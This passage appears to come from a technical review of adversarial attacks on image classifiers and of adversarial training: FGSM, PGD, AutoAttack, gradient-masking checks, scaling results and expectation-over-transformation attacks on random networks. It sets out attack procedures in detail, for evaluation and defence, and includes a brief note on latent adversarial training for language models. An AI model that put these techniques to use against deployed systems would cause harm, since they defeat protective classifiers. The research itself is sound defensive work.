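2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
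3. Multiply the signs by $\epsilon$ and add the result to the input.
4. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.

Where the gradient changes within the budget, a single long step can overshoot. PGD takes shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y,w)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves a point that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed point. In full, the attack works as follows:

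1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, with the weights held fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
5. Project: set any total change above $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and any below $-\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$.
6. Clip the pixel values to the valid range.
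7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a fixed number of times.
8. To strengthen the attack, restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. If a pixel's red value is 120, its random start is 125 and its gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection reduces to the upper limit of 128. Seven steps can move a value by 14 levels, and the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so most of it is within reach from any start. They did not use restarts in training because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

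Using the gradient's sign instead of its value makes the step size easier to choose, because every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by $\alpha$, however small that gradient is. With an ℓ2 budget, the attack usually scales the gradient to a fixed length, and the projection shortens $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that.

The name "descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss $L$. Optimisation textbooks usually state problems as minimisation, so PGD is described as minimising $-L$. Adversarial training first uses gradients to change the input so that the loss rises, then uses them to change the weights so that it falls.

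### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number, and changing it by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\delta-2\delta^2$. The attack can change the input by at most 0.5 in either direction. The slope of the loss is $1-4\delta$, which is zero at $\delta=0.25$, so this perturbation raises the loss the most, by 0.125.

At $\delta=0$ the slope is 1, so FGSM uses its whole budget to move to $\delta=0.5$. The linear approximation predicts that this will raise the loss by 0.5, but the actual increase is 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.

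Starting from zero with a step of 0.1, PGD moves to 0.1, where the gain is 0.08. The next two steps take it to 0.2 and 0.3, which both have a gain of 0.12. At 0.3 the slope is −0.2, so the fourth step goes back to 0.2, and the search alternates between the two points from then on. It has found 96% of the possible gain. A step of 0.02 would alternate between 0.24 and 0.26, with a gain of 0.1248, but would take 12 steps to reach 0.24.

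Such cycles also occur in real attacks. Once a search with a fixed step returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same cycle. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) detects this and either stops the search early, which saves a lot of computation, or uses the remaining steps for a new random start.

### Does PGD stand for all gradient attacks?

The curve in the example has one peak, and PGD reaches it from any start. A network's loss can have many peaks of different heights, so a single run might end on a low one. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times per image, the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss, without outliers. In the 20 runs per image that they plotted, the loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a few steps.

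The loss dipped between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so the linear approximation behind FGSM would predict that they lower the loss.

From these results they conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss will not find much higher peaks than PGD does. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such attacks, which they called first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where security is a claim about attackers with limited computation. They also conceded that isolated peaks with a much higher loss could exist. Their restarts are limited evidence against such peaks, because they only sample the peaks that PGD tends to reach.

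The results in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" show that the strength of a PGD attack depends on the number of steps and restarts. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93.2% under 40 steps from one start and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. These drops are compatible with different starts reaching tightly clustered losses, since a small rise in the loss can change the prediction on an image close to the decision boundary.

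Later comparisons disagree about whether better gradient methods exist. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which adds momentum and adjusts its own step size. With a fixed step, the loss and robust accuracy soon levelled off, while Auto-PGD kept improving and reached higher loss and lower robust accuracy. That contradicts the conjecture if "PGD" means fixed-step PGD. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reran the comparison on newer architectures without tuning and found that fixed-step PGD was often the stronger attack and that random restarts gave only marginal gains.

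A weaker form of the conjecture has held up better, at least for networks trained with PGD. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues with their own optimisation methods and reduced its accuracy to 47%, about what its creators had reported. Different gradient attacks, run for long enough, therefore seem to give similar results on these networks, but that doesn't make PGD a reliable test of networks trained in other ways.

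### What a weak attack does to training

In evaluation, a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In training it does more harm, because the weights adapt to it. Suppose the gain in the one-dimensional example becomes $k(\delta-2\delta^2)$, where $k$ is positive and depends on the weights. FGSM still goes to $\delta=0.5$ and gains nothing, although the true maximum gain is $0.125k$. If $k$ grows from 1 to 10, the true maximum rises from 0.125 to 1.25, but the loss that FGSM training measures doesn't change, so training does nothing to stop $k$ from growing. PGD with a step of 0.1 would find a gain of 1.2 at $k=10$, so training would reduce $k$.

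A network can lower its loss against FGSM in two ways, which the training objective treats equally. It can become less sensitive throughout the perturbation budget, or it can curve its loss surface so that FGSM's single step lands on a harmless point.

Goodfellow and colleagues could not have noticed the difference in the first experiments with FGSM training, because they tested with the same attack they used in training. They trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, and its error on FGSM images of digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size as a control, the error stayed at 86% to 90%. The network had clearly learned something from the attack, but they didn't test it against a longer search.

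### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers keep returning to single-step training because PGD requires so much computation. Each attack step adds one gradient computation per image to the one needed to update the weights. An epoch of FGSM training therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, and an epoch of seven-step PGD training takes about as much as eight.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that FGSM training can work if the attack starts from a random point. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

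| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

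FGSM training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. The two zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network first becomes fairly robust and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. The network overfits to the FGSM attack rather than to the training images, since the drop occurs on those images too.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a collapse around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so FGSM's single step had approximated PGD well. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Within one epoch, alignment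 fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image was no longer informative about the rest of the budget.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to the corners of the budget, where each pixel changes by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Training still gave a robust accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety is not essential. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Consistent with this, FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. A run with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.4%. All three runs stopped early.

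If that is right, a random start should only raise the budget at which training fails, and it does. Training worked up to a budget of 6/255 without a random start and up to 9/255 with one. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero again. PGD with two steps also collapsed, but at larger budgets.

Very small networks can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, and after the collapse one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they looked for a general remedy.

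### Remedies and recent explanations

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the training loss:

$$\Omega(x,y,w)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y,w),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y,w)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is uniform random noise within the budget. The penalty prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, which is good evidence that lost alignment is part of the cause. But it makes FGSM training about three times slower, which removes much of its speed advantage. Other methods change the attack. *SORA* (2026) describes one family that adds random noise to the attack and another that adapts the step size during training, including one method that does so separately for each image.

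Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods with the same network and training schedule, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods reached about 50% in under 3,000 seconds, and PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% in about 7,000. Some methods were unreliable. FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. ELLE, which penalises non-linearity in the loss, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, about what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, at 50.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached only 14.4%, while the best single-step method reached 26.6%.

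Newer papers offer several explanations of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the collapsed network had almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share, but this doesn't explain why the loss is so sudden. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so a network could learn to read the label from the perturbation instead of from the image. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises so sharply. It also fits the good results of LIET, a method in the benchmark that removes label information during training.

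*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks FGSM training every few dozen batches. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In the 200 to 300 batches before this collapse, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction had already fallen from 0.79 to 0.32.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and measured the loss along a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, although robustness fell by 69% to 77%. As with the factor $k$ above, the weights of a real network can move a long way towards failure with little change in the training loss.

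Pan counters collapse by resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. On CIFAR-10, the training method to which Pan added the reset collapsed in half of its runs without it and in none with it. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which suggests that something in plain FGSM training pushes the weights towards collapse, rather than the weights reaching it by random drift.

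### Gradient masking

After the collapse, the network exhibits gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Masking can also come from the design of a defence, a case that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They describe three causes. A defence may contain an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. It may be random, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or its computation may be so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

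Each of these hinders PGD without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker can get past a non-differentiable operation by running it normally and replacing it with a smooth approximation only when computing gradients. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average gradients over many runs. Nine defences from one 2018 conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

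They also list five warning signs:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

An attack that always found the true maximum would never produce the first four. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues passes the first two tests. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when using the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when using those of a separately trained copy.

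These signs can miss masking. A network that has collapsed under FGSM training passes the first test, because PGD fools it and FGSM does not. How useless the gradients look also depends on the number of PGD steps. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten steps found adversarial examples for most images. Even 50-step PGD can miss adversarial examples, either because it needs more steps or because finding them takes a different kind of attack. In the benchmark, the SSAT method had a robust accuracy of 51.5% under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack.

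Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have come to treat the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the list is not a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

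### Why a low training loss proves nothing

The search can fall short of the maximum, so the adversarial training loss is only a lower bound on the loss that training is supposed to reduce. A high value shows that the attack found perturbations that harm the network, but a low value can mean either that no such perturbations exist or that the search missed them. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for defences in general, where one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but the defence's creator has to show that no attack can succeed.

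Training makes the problem worse than it is for a network with fixed weights. An update can lower the measured loss by lowering the true maximum, which is the aim, or by widening the gap between the measured loss and the true maximum, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Telling these cases apart requires a stronger attack than the one used in training, or a method that doesn't depend on search.

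Exact methods are practical only for small problems. Wong and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% for a network trained with FGSM from a random start and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. The PGD attack had given 97.5% and 97.7%, so it missed adversarial examples for about 1% of the images or less. The solver would have taken too long at a budget of 0.3 or on networks for larger datasets, so they had only attack results for their CIFAR-10 networks.

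## How much robustness does adversarial training give a deterministic network, and what does it cost?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train networks that had a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They published their code and challenged other researchers to break the networks. By April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the same budget. It is a very large residual network trained partly on 300 million images from generative models. The leaderboard's ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of zero.

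In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use half that budget, 4/255, for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best network there in May 2026 was a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, trained with a method called MIMIR. It had a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%, compared with 62.56% and 29.22% for a 50-layer residual network from 2019.

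The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 record as the state of the art. Researchers may just be submitting fewer models, so this is not firm evidence that progress has stopped.

### AutoAttack

A defence may happen to resist one particular choice of PGD settings, so AutoAttack leaves the evaluator almost nothing to choose. It comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the same paper that introduced Auto-PGD, and it runs four attacks:

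- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio, a loss that depends only on the relative sizes of the network's scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that changes square patches of the image and needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

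The second loss, the logits ratio, deals with a simple form of gradient masking. A network can multiply all its scores (logits) by a large number without changing any of its answers. The probabilities then come so close to 0 and 1 that rounding can erase the cross-entropy gradient. The logits ratio divides the gap between the true label's score and the highest wrong label's score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the multiplication cancels out. Square Attack covers cases where no gradient is useful.

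Croce and colleagues compare attacks on 50 images and one adversarially trained network. PGD left the network with 58% accuracy, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left it with 54%, and the logits ratio then lowered this to 52%. The total drop is only three images, but full evaluations show similar gaps. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% for a CIFAR-10 network in 2020, and AutoAttack lowers that to 53.42%. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack was a stronger test than almost all of the original evaluations.

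AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Researchers added an operation called MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 network after training, which seemed to raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Bunzel's comparison still ranks MeanSparse first because it uses the raw AutoAttack figures.

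Croce and colleagues admit a defence to their leaderboard only if it has usable gradients, contains no optimisation loop and always gives the same output for the same input. These rules keep the results of a standard attack meaningful. The last rule excludes Bayesian networks that draw new weights for each prediction, so the leaderboard has no direct counterpart for them.

### What produced the gains

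The leaderboard shows roughly how much different factors contributed to progress on CIFAR-10, because several groups used the same architecture with different data. All the networks below are WideResNets, and the two numbers in their names give the depth and the widening factor of the layers.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
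| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 network is from Mądry and colleagues. A larger network and a better training procedure account for the first 13 points. Real photographs added almost nine more in 2020. Since then, most of the gains have come with images from diffusion models, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data because the models can learn from CIFAR-10's own training images. The quality of these images seems to matter more than their number. A network trained on 50 million images from a newer diffusion model did 4.6 points better than one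 trained on 100 million from an older model, though other training settings also differed and may explain some of the gap.

One group's results better isolate the effect of network size. With 100 million generated images, an 18-layer residual network reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Training also got much longer. The 2024 network processed 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. A network trained for that long on those 50,000 images alone would overfit them.

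### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built that network and tried to predict what further scaling would achieve. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven generator settings to vary image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images have the same statistics as real ones. The FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once. All runs used ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss.

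They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula borrowed from work on language models:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and unlimited data. $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID, and better images lower both.

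For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the best split between a larger network and more data. With good images and ten times the computation, the network should be about three times as large and trained on 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights, using the same amount of computation. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old network, which has 267 million weights. This is good evidence that the formula works near the range of the experiments.

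The longer-range predictions are less certain. The formula predicts a maximum robust accuracy near 90% with perfect, unlimited data. Reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The record network used a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates the curve by a factor of almost a billion in compute. The estimate also applies only to this training method and this family of networks, and a better algorithm would have different constants.

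To check whether the ceiling below 100% was an artefact of the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team classified these images and were right about 64% of the time on average, 25 points lower than on the clean versions. If people got all the other attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of the invalid images, the network gave the same wrong answer as most of the human labellers.

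Three labellers from the same team are a small sample, and the attack was optimised against the network instead of against people. The agreement between 90.46% and the ceiling could partly be luck. But the invalid images are a problem for the usual budget, whose only justification was that people still recognise the picture. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so most of the gap between the network and people remains.

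I can find no later result that overturns the prediction.

The best figure on RobustBench has stayed at 73.71%, which is consistent with slow gains but may also reflect the lack of new entries. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that ten times more training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Those attacks were black-box changes to images that did not search for the worst case, so the results are only loosely relevant to the 90% ceiling.

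### Computing cost

Ten attack steps are common on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for such an update at nine times that of an ordinary one. The factor is below eleven because each of the ten attack steps takes less compute than a full update, since it doesn't need the gradient for the weights. As a rough count, the forward pass, the gradient for the inputs and the gradient for the weights each take one unit of compute, so an ordinary update takes three units and an attack step takes two. Ten attack steps and one update then take 23 units, or 7.7 times the ordinary amount, and the additional clean passes in TRADES bring this close to nine.

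Each attack step takes more compute on larger images, which makes long attacks less practical. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three PGD steps, which by the same count triples the compute per update.

The multiplier applies to training runs that are already long. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training the language model Llama 7B took about $4\times10^{22}$ operations. Training their best classifier, which sorts tiny images into ten classes, took at least a fortieth of that.

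### Clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unaltered images less accurately than normally trained ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is unavoidable for some kinds of data. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label for 95% of inputs. Each input also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

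An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label. This moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, so its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

In this example, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading, so a classifier that gets the clean input right must get the attacked one wrong. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

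Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) reply in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the conflict comes from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires a model to predict the original label everywhere within the budget, even where the evidence in the altered input favours another label. They propose comparing the model's prediction with the correct label probabilities at the altered input instead. Under this definition, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly robust, and the classifier in the example above is right to change its answer.

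The invalid images on CIFAR-10 show that the premise of this reply is sometimes true. But the new definition doesn't help a user who needs the original label, and it has not produced much better networks so far. With one million generated images, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 has a clean accuracy of 89.01% and a robust accuracy of 63.35%, versus 88.54% and 64.20% for the comparable network in the table.

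Bunzel measured how large the loss is in practice by comparing the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. Where the clean accuracy of exactly the same architecture was known, the average losses were:

| Dataset and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.0 points |
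| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points |

The baselines come from published papers with different training procedures, so the figures are approximate. The best recent networks do better than these averages. The CIFAR-10 leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, although the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without generated images. The leader is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier of any kind, which reaches 99.5%.

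Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2018, so much of the early drop in accuracy came from limited data and networks. The remaining drop could reflect a true conflict between clean and robust accuracy, of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe, or it could shrink further. We can't tell which from the leaderboard, because nobody knows the best clean accuracy a perfectly robust classifier could have on these datasets.

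### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual and happens even when training uses a strong attack. In ordinary training, large networks often keep improving on test images long after they fit the training images.

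To fix this, they stopped training near the peak, which made a simple method competitive with newer ones. Their network, trained on the ordinary min-max loss, reaches 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 53.08% for the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues. Their network is also twice as wide, so early stopping doesn't explain the whole result. Still, comparing two training methods can mislead if one network was stopped at its peak and the other was trained past it.

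Early stopping avoids the decline but gives up whatever longer training could have added. Fresh data helps more, provided it is good enough. In the experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, overfitting set in sooner with lower-quality images, even though the networks almost never saw the same image twice. With their worst generator, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the network 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many images. Because of robust overfitting, adversarial training thus needs more data as well as more computation, and the record networks used generated images to supply it.

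### Other budgets and norms

Robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, an 18-layer residual network with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% that a classifier gets by giving the same answer for every image.

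Changing the norm exposes the network to perturbations it was not trained on. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value about 16 times as much as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues that testing in a single norm can hide the worst failures, and recommends testing in several. RobustBench keeps separate rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and groups that appear in both generally trained a separate network for each.

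Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on images altered by something other than an attack. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which Croce and colleagues say helps on average across the kinds of corruption in that test set.

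### Language models

Researchers also apply the min-max recipe to language models, mainly to stop hostile prompts from eliciting harmful answers. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so a gradient step can't change it slightly as it can a pixel. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the tokens, or the activations of an inner layer. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within a norm budget that makes a harmful answer most likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse anyway. This avoids a slow search over possible prompts, but the budget is harder to justify than for images, because most perturbed embeddings correspond to no actual text and an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt may move the embeddings much further than the budget allows. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that researchers have doubted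 whether large models can be made robust at all, given how much computation even CIFAR-10 requires.

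## How is a network with random weights attacked?

A Bayesian neural network may draw new weights for each prediction, so even a white-box attacker knows only the distribution of the weights. Similarly, in their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how a defence randomises but not the outcome. The attacker must choose one perturbation before the weights are drawn. The attack succeeds if the prediction averaged over the sampled networks favours a wrong label, even if some of those networks are not fooled.

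The averaged prediction is usually much less random than the weights. Feng and colleagues average over 100 draws of the weights for each prediction. If the probability of the true label has a standard deviation of 0.3 across networks, the average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.03. A network that always averages the same stored HMC samples is deterministic, and an attacker who has those samples can differentiate its exact prediction.

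### Expectation over transformation

The standard method for attacking random models comes from a different problem, making physical objects that fool a classifier from any viewpoint. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that adversarial images often stop working after a small rotation or a change of lighting. They treated the transformation as random and optimised its average effect, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). For transformations $t$ from a distribution $T$ and a chosen wrong label $y'$, the attack looks for the altered input $x'$ that maximises

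$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log p(y'\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the altered object visually close to the original, as measured by a distance $d$. Each gradient step draws new transformations and averages their gradients. The team 3D-printed a turtle with a texture made this way and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another incorrect class in 16 and a turtle in 2.

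To attack a network with random weights, the attacker samples weights instead of transformations. Athalye and colleagues used this method against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off randomly chosen neurons at prediction time, much as Monte Carlo dropout does. The original evaluation of the defence used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues summed ten gradients from independent draws at every step, which reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Accuracy stayed below 10% even under a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

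Making new random draws at each step matters because a perturbation can overfit to a fixed set of draws. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. In its original evaluation, the attack used a small fixed set of random patterns and accuracy was 32.8%, but EOT with new draws reduced this to zero.

### Average loss and loss of the average prediction

The name "expectation over transformation" doesn't settle what to average. The turtle attack averages log-probabilities, while the later work on randomised defences averages the classifier's output. Feng and colleagues cite both papers for an attack on the loss of the averaged prediction. With cross-entropy, the two candidates for a BNN are

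$$L_{\text{avg}}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(y\mid x+\delta,w)\big],\qquad L_{\text{pred}}(\delta)=-\ln\mathbb{E}_q\big[p(y\mid x+\delta,w)\big]$$

$L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average loss, and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the loss of the average prediction. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function. Since $-\ln$ is convex, $L_{\text{pred}}\le L_{\text{avg}}$ for every perturbation, with equality when all the networks give the true label the same probability.

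The two objectives can favour different perturbations. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely networks, and the attacker can choose between perturbations A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True-label probability, network 1 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| True-label probability, network 2 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Average loss | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Mean probability of the true label | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Loss of the average prediction | 0.67 | 0.92 |
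| Averaged prediction | Correct | Wrong |

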